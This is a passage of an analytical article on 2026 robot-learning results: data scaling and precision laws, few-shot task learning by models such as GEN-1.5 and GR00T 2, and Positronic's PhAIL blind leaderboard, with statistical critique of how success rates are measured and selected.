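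Combining the useful kinds of data brought further gains. The model trained on all of them succeeded in 72.6 percent of rollouts on simulated tasks it had not trained on. After training on 200 demonstrations of each of three long household jobs, it averaged 90.2 percent completion, which the researchers report as a 22.8 percent improvement over the same model pretrained on robot data alone. Completion is a more generous measure than success. The jobs averaged 13 steps, so if each step counted equally, a robot that always missed the last one would score 92 percent without finishing any job.

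None of the five kinds of data significantly changed success on tasks the model had already trained on. This matters more for the packing arm than the gains do, because its owner wants it to get better at a job it already does. The simulated tests ran 50 rollouts for each of 13 familiar tasks, so they could have missed a gain of a percentage point or two, but not a large one.

The result also conflicts with *What Matters* (2026), a survey of more than 200 papers, which concludes that varied data mainly improves performance in familiar conditions and that model design matters more when conditions change. The Toyota evidence is stronger here because the same team changed one kind of data at a time. The experiments with first-person human video also found the largest gains in unfamiliar surroundings.

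### Data and tight tolerances

Factories often need a robot to do one job very exactly. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained more than 100 policies in simulation to put a square peg into a square hole, stack narrow blocks and roll a ball to a target. They then varied the room for error. Their law for the number of demonstrations $N$ needed to reach a chosen success rate is

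$$\log_2 N = \frac{m}{P-c} + n,$$

where $P$ is the tolerance in millimetres, $m$ and $n$ are fitted constants, and $c$ is the tightest tolerance the whole system can approach. As $P$ gets close to $c$, the fraction grows without limit, and so does the data.

For 90 percent success with the peg, the fitted values are $m = 28.62$, $n = 7.42$ and $c = 2.35$. With a loose fit, where the hole leaves 10 millimetres of clearance,

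$$\log_2 N = \frac{28.62}{10 - 2.35} + 7.42 \approx 11.16, \qquad N \approx 2{,}300.$$

With a clearance of 5 millimetres,

$$\log_2 N = \frac{28.62}{5 - 2.35} + 7.42 \approx 18.22, \qquad N \approx 305{,}000.$$

Halving the clearance therefore multiplies the demonstrations by about 130. At 4 millimetres the law gives 28 million.

These numbers are rough. The researchers typically trained on a few hundred to a few thousand demonstrations, so 305,000 is a long extrapolation. Their separate fit of success against data gives about 195,000 demonstrations at 5 millimetres, roughly 60 times the 3,300 at 10. They also fitted the law to data requirements estimated from other fitted lines, which makes the agreement look better than it is. All the experiments were in simulation, where a script can produce demonstrations for free.

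The value of $c$ depends on the system. Removing the robot's wrist camera raised it from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres, which makes a 4-millimetre clearance almost unattainable with any amount of data. Changing the demonstrations lowered it to 1.27 millimetres. The original script realigned the peg twice at the mouth of the hole, so nearly identical images were paired with different movements. A new script inserted the peg directly. It failed about half the time at 5 millimetres, but the researchers kept only its successes, and the policy learned more from them than from the original demonstrations.

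This is the clearest case against scaling data alone, and a fairly good one for engineering. A better camera position or a cleaner demonstration can replace more data than anyone could collect. Given the exact positions of the peg and hole, the cautious script succeeded about 98 percent of the time at 5 millimetres with no training. A factory that can measure those positions accurately might not need a learned policy for this job.

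### Better data, larger models and practice

Supporters of scaling can answer that most of these failures come from adding the wrong data. *When Does Legacy Data Start to Help?* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) tested when old recordings remain useful after a robot gets new cameras and a new gripper. Each result comes from 60 trials on the real robot. With 4.3 hours of new recordings, the robot put a flower in a vase 10 percent of the time, and adding 17 hours of old recordings did not change that rate. With 15.6 hours of more careful new recordings, it succeeded 23 percent of the time without the old recordings and 87 percent with them.

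Those two batches differed in quality as well as length, but a test on watering a plant changed only the length. Adding eight hours of old recordings did not help a robot with half an hour of new ones. With an hour and a half of new recordings, the old ones raised success from 40 to 78 percent, and with eight hours they added about three points. The researchers think a model must be able to tell the stages of a job apart, such as approaching, gripping and pouring, before it can learn from another robot's version of each stage, but they have not measured this inside the model. If mixing data fails, the new robot may only need another hour of demonstrations.

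Data quality mattered there as well. For inserting a pen, 13.6 hours of careful recordings gave a 72 percent success rate, while 18.6 hours of earlier, less careful recordings gave 57 percent. This fits Generalist AI's finding that pretraining datasets from different suppliers produce noticeably different models.

According to *An Efficient Metric for Data Quality Measurement in Imitation Learning* (2026), even a small share of poor demonstrations can badly degrade a pretrained model during post-training. Removing them automatically is difficult. *Auditing Demonstration Curation Metrics* (2026) found that scoring methods based only on movement miss the kinds of defect that cause the damage. A smooth movement towards the wrong object, for example, would score well.

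Some evidence supports the case for larger models. When Xu and colleagues trained a small network to roll the ball, its success barely depended on the amount of data. With a wider network, success followed an almost perfect power law as data increased. The pooling experiment used only one model size, so it can't rule out that its network was also too small.

For reliability, the most important reply to these results is that robots can also improve through practice, and it is the reply these studies tested least. In reinforcement learning, a robot tries a task and learns from how well each attempt went, so it can focus on the moments where it fails, such as finding the mouth of the hole in an insertion task. Developers normally start from a policy trained on demonstrations, because a real robot exploring from nothing would take far too long. NVIDIA has used reinforcement learning to improve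 GR00T 2 on insertion tasks. All four of the main studies in this section relied on imitation, so their curves don't show how quickly practice reduces failures.

### From 90 to 99.9 percent

Several of these researchers fitted power laws to the failure rate or to the shortfall from a perfect score. With an exponent of $a$, cutting failures tenfold takes $10^{1/a}$ times as much data, and raising success from 90 to 99.9 percent takes $10^{2/a}$ times as much. The table applies these formulas to exponents from Xu and colleagues for the peg and blocks and from Shi and colleagues for the rest.

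| What the extra data was | Exponent $a$ | Data to go from 90 to 99% | Data to go from 90 to 99.9% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peg demonstrations, 10 mm clearance | 0.72 | 25 times | 600 times |
| Peg demonstrations, 5 mm clearance | 0.35 | 720 times | 520,000 times |
| Demonstrations of stacking blocks 20 mm wide | 0.26 | 7,000 times | 49 million times |
| Demonstrations of wiping a table | 0.67 | 31 times | 970 times |
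| The same, after evening out operators' speeds | 1.01 | 10 times | 95 times |
| Demonstrations of making a sandwich | 0.36 | 600 times | 360,000 times |
| Pretraining on AgiBot World | 0.08 | 3 trillion times | $10^{25}$ times |

These are not reliable forecasts, because they extend short curves a very long way and Shi and colleagues measured partial scores instead of complete successes. The comparison between rows is more trustworthy. Demonstrations of the job itself reduce failures far faster than more general pretraining does, and cleaning up the table-wiping demonstrations cut the data needed to reach 99.9 percent tenfold.

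More data looks most promising for the loosest peg. Six hundred times 2,300 is about 1.4 million demonstrations. At 20 seconds each, not counting the time to reset the peg, they would take 7,600 hours, or about a year of work for four people. A factory that inserts the same part millions of times might pay for that, but nobody would pay for it separately for each of the hundreds of jobs in a home.

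Where a robot can retry a task, retrying improves reliability with far less data. A robot that succeeds 97 percent of the time reaches 99.9 percent with one more try, if it notices every failure and its attempts are independent. On the 10-millimetre curve, going from 90 to 97 percent takes about five times the data, or roughly 12,000 demonstrations. A reliable check and a second attempt would then replace the well over a million more demonstrations needed to reach 99.9 percent without retries.

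## Learning new tasks and working in new places

A robot that does hundreds of different jobs in a home has to learn each one from very little data. Developers test this by giving a pretrained model a few demonstrations of a new task, or none, and counting how often it succeeds. The success rates they published in 2026 range from 40 to 99 percent. Much of the difference comes from how much data the robot had on the task and how the developer chose the tasks.

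### An hour of data per task

In April 2026, Generalist, the startup behind GEN-0, announced its successor, GEN-1. The company pretrained GEN-1 on more than half a million hours of recordings from devices worn by people at work, with no robot data. It then added about an hour of robot data for each new task, so the model learned the task and the robot's body at the same time. The table gives success rates in percent on the three tasks for which Generalist published a comparison.

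| Task | GEN-0 design without pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2 | 50 | 99 |
| Folding boxes | 13 | 81 | 99 |
| Packing phones | 42 | 62 | 99 |
| Average | 19 | 64 | 99 |

The first two columns compare one design with and without pretraining, so the 45-point gap between them is good evidence that pretraining helps. We can't attribute the 35-point gap between GEN-0 and GEN-1 to scale alone. GEN-1 had more data and computing power, but it also learned from its own attempts, received human guidance during post-training and used new techniques for running the model. Generalist thinks "system" is a more accurate word for GEN-1 than "model", because so much of its performance depends on components around the network.

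The version without pretraining is also a weak baseline. An engineer with only an hour of data would not normally train a large network from scratch. A small policy for a single job or a hand-written program would be a more realistic comparison, but Generalist tested neither. Lin, Hu and colleagues trained towel-folding policies on data that four people recorded in one afternoon, and the policies succeeded about 90 percent of the time in places that were not in the training data.

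GEN-1 was also fast, folding a box in about 12 seconds, against roughly 34 for GEN-0 and π0 on identical boxes. Generalist timed the folding from first touch to finished box, which excludes fetching the cardboard and moving the box away. The robot could fold at most about 300 boxes an hour. At 99 percent success and two minutes of help per failure, it would need six minutes of help an hour, the same as the packing station, so it is close to being a product for somebody who folds boxes all day.

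Generalist admits that some tasks it attempted did not reach these rates, but it does not say how many. It also gives no rollout counts for the 99 percent figures. If each came from 100 rollouts with one failure, the true rate could be as low as about 94.6 percent.

### What the unbroken runs prove

The company also published videos of GEN-1 working for long periods without anyone stepping in. These runs do have counts, so the $3/n$ rule applies. The third column of the table gives the highest plausible failure rate for each run, and the last column gives the chance that a robot with exactly 99 percent reliability would complete the run on its first try.

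| Task | Successes in a row | Failure rate could be as high as | Chance for a 99 percent robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Folding T-shirts | 86 | 3.5% | 42% |
| Packing phones | 100 | 3% | 37% |
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Folding boxes | 200 | 1.5% | 13% |
| Packing blocks | 1,800 | 0.17% | 1 in 70 million |

Showing better than 99 percent reliability takes about 300 successes in a row, and only the block-packing run is that long. The other four runs are consistent with 99 percent, but also with slightly lower reliability.

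The rule holds only if the company decided when to start counting before it saw the results. A company that films for days and publishes the best stretch can show a result much better than its robot's average. A robot that folds shirts with 97 percent reliability, and so needs help about once every 33 shirts, would on average produce a run of 86 within its first 420 shirts or so. Selection matters much less for the blocks, because even a robot with 99.5 percent reliability would have to pack about 1.7 million on average before it managed 1,800 in a row.

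Blocks are rigid and much alike, though, and the auto-parts task shows more clearly how GEN-1 copes when something goes wrong. When a washer slipped in the gripper, the robot sometimes put it down and picked it up again, sometimes pushed it partly into a slot to shift its grip, and sometimes used its other hand. Engineers of a classical system would have had to anticipate the slip and write a recovery routine for it. Generalist also warns that the robot can improvise in ways the customer does not want.

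### Learning from a single example

GEN-1.5, which followed in August 2026, needs no further training to attempt a new task. The model keeps the last 30 seconds of video and other sensor readings in its working memory. A user adds a 3- to 12-second recording of the task to that memory, made with handheld grippers or by the robot itself. The model then carries out the task based on what its cameras show, without changing its parameters. Researchers call this in-context learning, and chatbots do something similar when a user types an example before a question.

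In Generalist's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, the average success rate from one example was 59 percent over ten short tasks, including opening jars, working zippers and taking money out of a wallet. The company then recorded five minutes of data per task, or about 50 demonstrations, and adjusted the model's parameters ten times to reduce its prediction error. Success rose to 83 percent. Training earlier robot models on a new task typically took tens of thousands of such adjustments. The ten adjustments changed GEN-1.5's parameters by less than 0.15 percent, and Generalist infers that the tuning rearranges knowledge the model already has.

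Generalist describes the process as "closer to reminding the model of something it nearly knows", which seems right. It did not add the ten tasks to its pretraining data on purpose, but it recorded people in homes, warehouses and factories, so the data must include someone opening a jar. The result shows how easily a user can call up a skill that is close to the pretraining data, but it is much weaker evidence about jobs that nobody has recorded.

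Generalist looked for evidence that its model could do something absent from its training data. It fine-tuned the model on five minutes of people sweeping a block into a bowl with a brush, then gave the robot a dustpan. The robot scooped up the block and tipped it into the bowl. Generalist searched text descriptions of nearly 1.9 million scenes in the pretraining data and found nothing similar. A text search can miss a poorly described scene, and the company gives no success rate for the dustpan, so the result is promising but anecdotal.

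Models tuned only to put one block into one bowl sometimes improvised beyond the task, sorting several blocks by colour. A tester might count that as a success or a failure, but a warehouse operator who needed an order packed would count it as a failure.

Users can also put two examples into memory to have the robot do two tasks in sequence, such as unzipping a pouch and then taking out the money. If each task succeeds independently 59 percent of the time, both will succeed about 35 percent of the time. One example can therefore get a robot started on a job quickly, but it doesn't make the robot reliable enough to work unsupervised.

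### NVIDIA's fifty tasks

NVIDIA announced GR00T 2, a WAM pretrained mostly on first-person human video, in November 2026. It tested the model on 50 tasks that the robot had not practised. The average success rate was 40 percent with no demonstrations, 71 percent with one per task and 95 percent with five. The five demonstrations totalled less than three minutes of robot data, and tuning the model on them took about half an hour on a gaming graphics card.

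Infobae's *Nvidia presentó un modelo de IA que enseña a robots* (2026) reports, citing NVIDIA's documentation, that the company chose the 50 tasks from those that had already passed 80 percent success after five demonstrations. This excluded any task the robot learned slowly and guaranteed a high average for five demonstrations.

How much this inflates the 95 percent depends on how many tasks NVIDIA discarded. Suppose it tried 100 tasks and the 50 it left out averaged 40 percent after five demonstrations. The average over all 100 would then be about 68 percent. Luck can inflate the score further if the rollouts used to select a task also count towards its score. A robot with a true success rate of 75 percent on a task would succeed in at least nine of ten rollouts about a quarter of the time, and the task would pass the threshold.

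The comparison between zero, one and five demonstrations is more useful because all three figures come from the same tasks. One demonstration cut the failure rate from 60 to 29 percent, and four more cut it to 5 percent. Between one and five demonstrations, failures fell slightly faster than the data grew, a steeper decline than in almost all the fitted curves from imitation experiments. If the trend continued, the robot would reach 99 percent success after about 22 demonstrations. That is almost certainly too optimistic, because selecting tasks the robot learned quickly makes the curve steeper, and GEN-1 used about an hour of robot data per task to reach 99 percent.

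The zero-demonstration success rate varied a good deal between tasks. The robot completed 40 of the 50 tasks at least once. The other ten contributed nothing to the average, so it must have succeeded about half the time on those 40. Trying again would help with the 40 but probably not with the other ten.

In NVIDIA's tests, robots lit a match, a task Brooks used to show how much people depend on touch. GR00T 2 doesn't process touch data, which may be why, as the researchers admit, it can miss subtle errors such as a screw turned only halfway. A smaller version, GR00T 2 Turbo, runs on a computer inside a humanoid robot. The robot served popcorn in all 48 trials, though its true failure rate could still be as high as about 6 percent. It succeeded less than half the time at wiping up a liquid with a towel under its foot.

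NVIDIA also tested how much human video helped a robot called Dexter, according to *Nvidia научила роботов перенимать навыки у людей* (2026), a Russian report on the release. Across 72 tasks, success on the real robot rose from 50 to 70 percent as NVIDIA increased the share of human video from none to all of it. In another test, a person with cameras on the head and wrists recorded four laboratory procedures. Dexter then carried out all four with its two mechanical hands, although nobody had steered it through any of them. If that works more widely, someone who knows a job could teach it to a robot by doing it, without an expensive operator.

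NVIDIA also had GR00T 2 practise insertion tasks with reinforcement learning. Practice will produce many near misses, which five good demonstrations may not contain.

### Tasks chosen by someone else

The Chinese company X Square Robot tested its VLA, WALL-OSS-1.0, on a much wider range of tasks. The model succeeded on 55.1 percent of 312 real-robot tasks without having seen demonstrations of them. According to Exame's *IA para robôs chineses acerta pouco mais da metade das tarefas inéditas* (2026), the evaluators chose the tasks, which included handling unknown objects, using tools and coordinating two arms. X Square published the result itself, without an independent evaluation. Still, a test that keeps the tasks the robot fails is a better guide to how it will handle a customer's new request.

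The figure matches 172 successes in 312 attempts, which is consistent with one attempt at each task. If so, chance alone leaves a range of about 50 to 61 percent. One attempt per task measures breadth well, but it can't show whether the robot is reliable at any of them. If the robot has a 55 percent chance at every task, it would succeed at least once in three attempts on about 91 percent of them. If it always succeeds at 55 percent of tasks and always fails at the rest, extra attempts wouldn't help. GR00T 2's results suggest a mixture of the two.

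The model's breadth comes partly from how X Square trains it. Most VLAs start from a trained vision-language model and learn movement afterwards. 爱范儿's *自变量发布 WALL-API-1.0，主流榜单超越 Astra，扛起具身智能「预训练」的大旗* (2026) explains that X Square converts movements into discrete codes so that a single network can train on text, images and movements together from the beginning. A second stage adds a component that turns what the network has learned into smooth motion. Much of the training data comes from handheld grippers.

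The company also collects data where the model is weakest. A software agent looks for tasks likely to be difficult, and the robot tries them. When it fails, a person takes over, finishes that step and hands control back. The system records both the mistake and the correction for later training. This is a small version of Goldberg's data flywheel, except that the data comes from practice instead of commercial work.

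WALL-OSS-1.0 also has a narrow job, turning parcels over, lining up barcodes and picking out problem items for a large logistics company. 中金在线's *自变量发布具身基础模型WALL-OSS-1.0* (2026), which carries X Square's own account, reports that the model needed about 10 hours of data from the production line to reach production standard, whereas a system without pretraining would need more than 1,000. A hundredfold reduction in data would be a strong argument for pretraining if it holds up, but the account doesn't define production standard, which could mean a success rate of 95 percent or 99.9 percent.

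Results depend heavily on the scoring, as tests of an earlier model from the same company show. X Square Robot (2026) tested Wall-OSS-0.5 on a fixed set of 17 tasks and gave credit for partly finished work. During pretraining, the model's average score rose from 26.1 to 50.0 out of 100 on tasks that appeared in the training data and from 24.2 to 53.6 on tasks that did not. The final score was higher on the unfamiliar tasks, most likely because they were easier. A gap between familiar and unfamiliar tasks, or the lack of one, means little unless the two sets are equally hard.

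Long jobs are harder still for a robot that has no data on them. Skild's S1 model completes about 66 percent of individual steps. By the chain formula, a job of five such steps would succeed

$$0.66^5 \approx 0.125$$

of the time, or about once in eight attempts. If the robot noticed every failure and could try each step twice, it would finish about 54 percent of jobs, and with three tries per step about 82 percent. These figures assume that a failed step leaves things as they were, which is often untrue in a kitchen. To finish nine jobs in ten without any retries, S1 would have to succeed at nearly 98 percent of steps.

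### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar robots

A new place can be as difficult for a robot as a new task. Figure, which makes humanoid robots, tested its Helix 2.5 model in 30 unfamiliar homes. The model succeeded 56 percent of the time, compared with 9 percent for a version trained without Figure's data on human behaviour. The result supports the decision by some companies to pay for recordings of people, and is consistent with the earlier experiments on first-person human video.

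Thirty homes is a large test for robotics but a small sample of the world's homes. Attempts in the same home share its lighting, furniture and clutter, so they tend to succeed or fail together. In the extreme case, where every attempt in a home has the same outcome, the test would contain only 30 independent results. The true success rate could then be anywhere from about 38 to 74 percent, which is still above 9 percent.

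In a test by Physical Intelligence, π0.7 folded shirts on a robot it had not been trained to fold shirts on. A skill that transfers between robots needs to be recorded only once, which would ease the data shortage. A company that replaced its robot arms could also keep the skills trained on the old ones.

Its other well-known demonstration, using an air fryer, led to a dispute over how new the task was to the model, which is partly a dispute about what "new" means. A model that never trained on a complete air fryer job may still have trained on pulling out drawers, putting food into containers and pushing things shut. Some people would call the job new because it combines these movements in a new way. Those who call it familiar because the model has trained on each movement would expect the robot to fail at a job that needs a movement that wasn't in its training.

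A robot that recombines familiar movements may be enough for a buyer, since most housework applies a modest number of movements to different objects. Researchers forecasting progress need to know more precisely how new each test task is. For every test task, a developer could publish the nearest examples in its training data, as Generalist did for the dustpan, so that readers can judge how much the task differs from them.

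### Comparing the tests

The four tests in the table below measured different things, and each design favours a certain kind of result.

| Test | Who chose the tasks | Size | What counted as success | What the result leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEN-1 | Generalist | Three tasks, no rollout counts | Finishing the task | Tasks that did not reach 99 percent |
| GEN-1.5 | Generalist | Ten tasks, no rollout counts | Finishing one short task | Long jobs |
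| GR00T 2 | NVIDIA, from tasks above 80 percent after five demonstrations | 50 tasks | Finishing the task | Tasks that the robot learned slowly |
| WALL-OSS-1.0 | The evaluators | 312 tasks, apparently one attempt each | Finishing the task | Reliability on any one task |

Helix 2.5 belongs with WALL-OSS-1.0 because both handled variety and neither result comes from practicing one fixed job. The next table lists the results from lowest to highest. Success mostly rises with the amount of task-specific data.

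| Data on the task itself | Model | Average success |
|---|---|---|
| None | GR00T 2 | 40% |
| None | WALL-OSS-1.0 | 55% |
| One example | GEN-1.5 | 59% |
| One demonstration and brief tuning | GR00T 2 | 71% |
| Five minutes | GEN-1.5 | 83% |
| Five demonstrations, under three minutes | GR00T 2 | 95% |
| About an hour, with practice | GEN-1 | 99% |

Robots do well on narrow tasks they have data for and only moderately well on open-ended ones. Part of this gap is due to selection, since the two highest figures come from the two tests whose developers left out tasks that went badly. But selection can't explain all of it, because a few minutes of data on a job clearly help a great deal. With that data, GR00T 2 went from 40 to 95 percent on one set of tasks, and GEN-1.5 went from 59 to 83 percent on another.

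The benefit of human recordings looks more even across developers when measured by failure rates. Pretraining cut GEN-0's average failure rate from 81 to 36 percent. Human-behaviour data cut Helix 2.5's from 91 to 44 percent, and human video cut GR00T 2's on Dexter from 50 to 30 percent. In each case, the recordings removed roughly half of the failures. Figure's sixfold rise in success looks far more impressive than NVIDIA's 20-point gain mostly because Figure's model performed so badly without the data.

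These tests are good evidence that a pretrained model reduces the work needed for each new job, which is one part of the case for scaling. One person could record an hour of robot data for each of 500 jobs in about three months, while building perception, grasping and recovery by hand for the same jobs would take far longer. The tests are much weaker evidence about which approach produces a dependable robot for a given job, because no developer ran a well-engineered combined system on the same tasks with the same hour of preparation.

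A shopkeeper with one fixed job could probably use a robot that learns as GEN-1 does, if a 99 percent success rate is enough. A household would be worse served by a robot that succeeds 55 percent of the time on unfamiliar jobs, because the owner would have to stay and watch each one and might prefer to do it themselves. Showing the robot once would help, but only if an ordinary person can record a usable demonstration. GR00T 2's five demonstrations were recorded on the robot itself, which normally requires teleoperation equipment and some skill. GEN-1.5's handheld grippers come closer to something an owner could use, but with a lower success rate.

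Quick learning also means that testing a robot can take much longer than demonstrating the task. GR00T 2's demonstrations lasted about 36 seconds each, so five of them took about three minutes. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the robot succeeds at least 99 percent of the time would require about 300 attempts without a failure. At 36 seconds each, those attempts would take about three hours, plus the time to reset the scene after each one.

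## Blind tests with production measures

Developers ran nearly all the tests of new tasks themselves, on robots they had set up. A warehouse manager choosing between two models would rather have an outsider test both on the same arm and the same job, without knowing which model was running. In March 2026, Positronic Robotics, whose software trains and runs robot models, launched a test of this kind called PhAIL (Physical AI Leaderboard). It measures speed and how much human help the robots need, as well as success.

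### How the test works

The task is bin-to-bin picking, a simpler version of the packing arm's job. A robot arm with a two-fingered gripper moves items one at a time from one container, or tote, to another. One camera looks over the arm's shoulder and another is on its wrist. The items are wooden spoons, towels, scissors and batteries.

An operator fills the first tote, typically with eight items, and presses start. Software picks the next model at random, and the operator doesn't know which one it is. The model gets 30 seconds per item, about ten times as long as a person needs by hand. The operator steps in only to stop something unsafe, such as a robot trying to put one tote inside the other.

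The first four models were π0.5, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.6, Hugging Face's SmolVLA and ACT, a small network with no pretraining on other robot data. Positronic trained all four on the same set of about 13 hours of teleoperated recordings, using default training recipes. It publishes those recordings and the video and sensor data from every test run, so anyone can check the results.

The blinding has one gap. Software works out when each item landed in the tote, but its count disagreed with the operator's in 42 percent of episodes. In those cases one reviewer went through the video, and a reviewer can often recognise a model by how it moves. Arkhangelskiy, Positronic's founder, argues that this matters little because the operator's blind count determines the number of successes and the reviewer only corrects the times.

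### Time to success

Let $T$ be the time a robot takes to place an item, counted from the previous successful placement. PhAIL's basic result for each model is the curve

$$F(t) = P(T \le t),$$

the share of items the robot places within $t$ seconds. A fast robot's curve rises early, and a reliable robot's curve ends close to 1.

PhAIL sets $T = \infty$ for unrecoverable failures, in which the item falls off the table, the item is still lying outside the totes when the episode ends, or the operator has to hit the safety stop. The curve therefore levels off below 1, and the gap is the rate of unrecoverable failure. When time runs out, the robot might have placed the item a few seconds later, so $T$ is known only to be longer than the elapsed time. PhAIL includes these cases without treating them as successes or failures by using the Kaplan–Meier estimator, which medical researchers use to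 account for patients who are still alive when a trial ends.

A single score needs an average time per item, and an average that includes infinity is useless. PhAIL therefore caps each time at 240 seconds:

$$R = \int_0^{240} \bigl(1 - F(t)\bigr)\,dt.$$

Human-relative throughput is $R$ for a person steering the same robot divided by $R$ for the model. Positronic calculates it for each of the four kinds of object and averages the results.

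The cap has a large effect on $R$. An arm that places every item in 12 seconds has $R = 12$. If it places 95 percent of items in 12 seconds and drops the rest on the floor, a 240-second cap gives $R = 0.95 \times 12 + 0.05 \times 240 = 23.4$, so losing one item in twenty nearly doubles $R$. With a 30-second cap, $R$ would be only 12.9. The cap determines how heavily $R$ penalizes a lost item, and a warehouse that can cheaply pick things up off the floor might prefer a lower one.

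The choice of measure can also change which model ranks first. GR00T placed the most items within 30 seconds, at 51 percent, compared with 47 percent for π0.5 and 44 percent for ACT. On human-relative throughput, π0.5 led with 13.8 percent, followed by GR00T with 13.3, ACT with 10.5 and SmolVLA with 6.4. ACT most often placed an item faster than the person did, but it also dropped the largest share of items outside the workspace.

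The half-point difference between π0.5 and GR00T is well within the margin of error. Arkhangelskiy estimates that separating them would take about 45 rollouts per model and object with a test that compares whole curves by the largest vertical gap between them. A test that counts only successes and failures would need 600 to 1,500 paired rollouts to detect a five-point difference. The two estimates don't describe exactly the same difference, so the comparison is approximate, but a test that uses the time of every placement should need fewer runs. The curve test shows only that two models differ, not which is better.

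### The results of March 2026

Positronic's launch post, *Introducing PhAIL*, gives the results in units a warehouse would use. Completion is the share of items placed before time ran out.

| Who or what did the picking | Items per hour (UPH) | Completion | Running time between failures or assists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person, by hand | 1,331 | 100% | – |
| Person steering the robot | 330 | 100% | – |
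| π0.5 | 64 | 48.5% | 4.0 minutes |
| GR00T N1.6 | 60 | 47.7% | 3.9 minutes |
| ACT | 44 | 35.0% | 3.6 minutes |
| SmolVLA | 18 | 10.8% | 2.7 minutes |

A person controlling the robot works at a quarter of their speed by hand, so much of the speed gap between the models and manual work comes from the arm, the gripper and the controls. The best model still reached only 19 percent of the speed of a person controlling the robot and 5 percent of the speed by hand.

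It also needed help about every four minutes, after moving about four items. If each fix took two minutes, as at the packing station, the robot would move about 43 items an hour and need 20 minutes of a person's help. That person could have moved about 440 items by hand in that time.

The four-minute figure is probably due in part to the protocol, however. Episodes were limited to four minutes, or 30 seconds for each of eight items, and between 64 and 89 percent of them ran out of time, depending on the model. Arkhangelskiy shows that a longer time limit raises the measure. A slow robot might therefore go longer between assists than the table suggests if nobody interrupted it.

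Even with more time, these robots would not have reached the 99 percent reliability that warehouse picking needs, because every model dropped between 3.5 and 5.7 percent of items outside the workspace.

π0.5 and GR00T, which started from large pretrained models, moved 64 and 60 items an hour, while ACT moved 44. SmolVLA was also pretrained but came last by a wide margin. It has 450 million parameters, while π0.5 and GR00T have about 3 billion each. This difference is at least consistent with Generalist AI's claim that small models can't absorb enough physical experience.

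### Training time and camera position

Positronic had recorded much more data for some objects than for others. The table gives averages across the four models.

| Object | Training recordings | Completion | Items per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wooden spoons | 340 minutes | 50.3% | 71.0 |
| Towels | 178 minutes | 38.4% | 48.2 |
| Scissors | 160 minutes | 25.9% | 32.4 |
| Batteries | 134 minutes | 27.3% | 34.8 |

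Positronic reports a correlation of 0.96 between minutes of data and items per hour. But the correlation covers only four objects, each with a single amount of data, so it can't show how much of the spoons' advantage comes from the extra recordings and how much from spoons being easy to grip. Training the same model on 130 and then 340 minutes of spoon data would separate these effects. The towels did far better than the scissors with less than 20 minutes more data, which suggests that the object matters a good deal.

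Positronic also moved the outside camera and the destination tote between runs. When both were on the same side of the table, the camera had a clear view. When they were on opposite sides, the source tote hid part of the destination, and GR00T's completion rate fell from 57.8 to 35.6 percent, while π0.5's fell from 51.1 to 45.0 percent. GR00T did better than π0.5 with the clear view but worse with the partly blocked one, so a test that used only one arrangement would have produced a misleading ranking.

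An engineer installing GR00T in a warehouse could gain up to 22 points without new data by mounting the camera on the better side. Few of the scaling experiments showed a gain that large from a tenfold increase in recordings.

### The table of November 2026

By November 2026, the leaderboard had new models and reported speed in tasks per minute.

| Who or what did the task | Success rate | Tasks per minute | Tasks per hour |
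|---|---|---|---|
| Best model | 71.2% | 3.08 | 185 |
| Person steering the robot | 94.7% | 1.83 | 110 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 64.1% | 0.45 | 27 |

The best model belongs to the FLUX-mimic line. The image-generation company Black Forest Labs built it with the startup mimic robotics on top of a model trained mainly to predict video, according to the company's *FLUX 3 x mimic* (2026). That makes it a WAM, unlike the four models in the March table. OpenAI's general-purpose model, GPT-6 Astra, came within about seven points of the best model's success rate but took more than two minutes per task.

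The rise from 64 items an hour in March to 185 tasks an hour in November doesn't show that robots became three times faster, because the two tests aren't directly comparable. In March, a person steering the robot placed an item every 11 seconds and completed everything. In November, a person steering the robot took 33 seconds per task and failed about one time in twenty. People are unlikely to have become three times slower at the same work, so either a November task is longer or harder than moving one item, or the November timing includes something the March timing left out.

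Positronic had planned changes, any of which would slow a person down. Arkhangelskiy wrote that insertion and small-part assembly would come next, and in April slides, *Nebius Build Berlin* (Arkhangelsky, 2026), he announced a two-armed robot and custom tasks. The numbers don't measure a trend until the same model and the same task appear in both tables.

Comparing a model's speed with that of a person steering the robot is a little safer, because within each table both did the same job. The best model worked at 19 percent of the person's speed in March and 168 percent in November, so a learned model has now beaten a person at the controls on speed. This comparison can still mislead, because steering slows people down more on some jobs than on others. Lining up a small part through a camera, without a sense of touch, is much harder than dropping a towel in a tote.

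It also failed more than five times as often. At 185 attempts an hour, a success rate of 71.2 percent means about 53 failures. If a remote worker finishes each failed task by steering the robot at the speed in the table, that takes about 29 minutes an hour. One person could therefore look after two robots and complete about 370 tasks an hour, compared with 110 by steering one robot alone. But if people are four times faster by hand than by steering, as they were in March, one person standing at the table would complete about 440. The robots would then be worth using only where nobody can stand at the table or where remote labour is much cheaper.

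### One model, three success rates

The success rate of FLUX 3 Action, an open WAM with 7 billion parameters, depends heavily on the test. Black Forest Labs' *FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reports that the model succeeded in 42.9 percent of rollouts on RoboLab-120, a set of simulated tasks. On PhAIL in November, it succeeded 63.7 percent of the time. In September, Le Fil IA's *Black Forest Labs lance FLUX 3 Action* (2026) reported that it had succeeded in 28 of 30 attempts, or 93 percent, in a separate blind test by Positronic on a real arm. Software agents write Le Fil IA's articles, and no human edits them before publication, so the 93 percent figure deserves some caution.

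Chance can't explain the gap between the two Positronic results, because 28 successes in 30 attempts imply a true rate of at least 78 percent. The tasks or conditions must have been different. FLUX 3 Action beat NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 Nano, which beat π0.5, on both RoboLab-120 and the 30-attempt test, although the top two were only one success apart in the 30-attempt test. A leaderboard can therefore help buyers choose a model, but they should not expect its success rate to carry over to their own site.

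### Other real-robot leaderboards

*RoboArena* (2025) takes nearly the opposite approach from PhAIL, arguing that robot models are now general enough for testers to abandon a single standard set-up. Volunteers with the same kind of robot arm compare pairs of models on tasks they choose, and the leaderboard converts these comparisons into chess-style ratings. This covers far more scenes than testing at one table in one room. But a rating shows only which model tends to do better, so two models can have very different ratings even if both perform badly.

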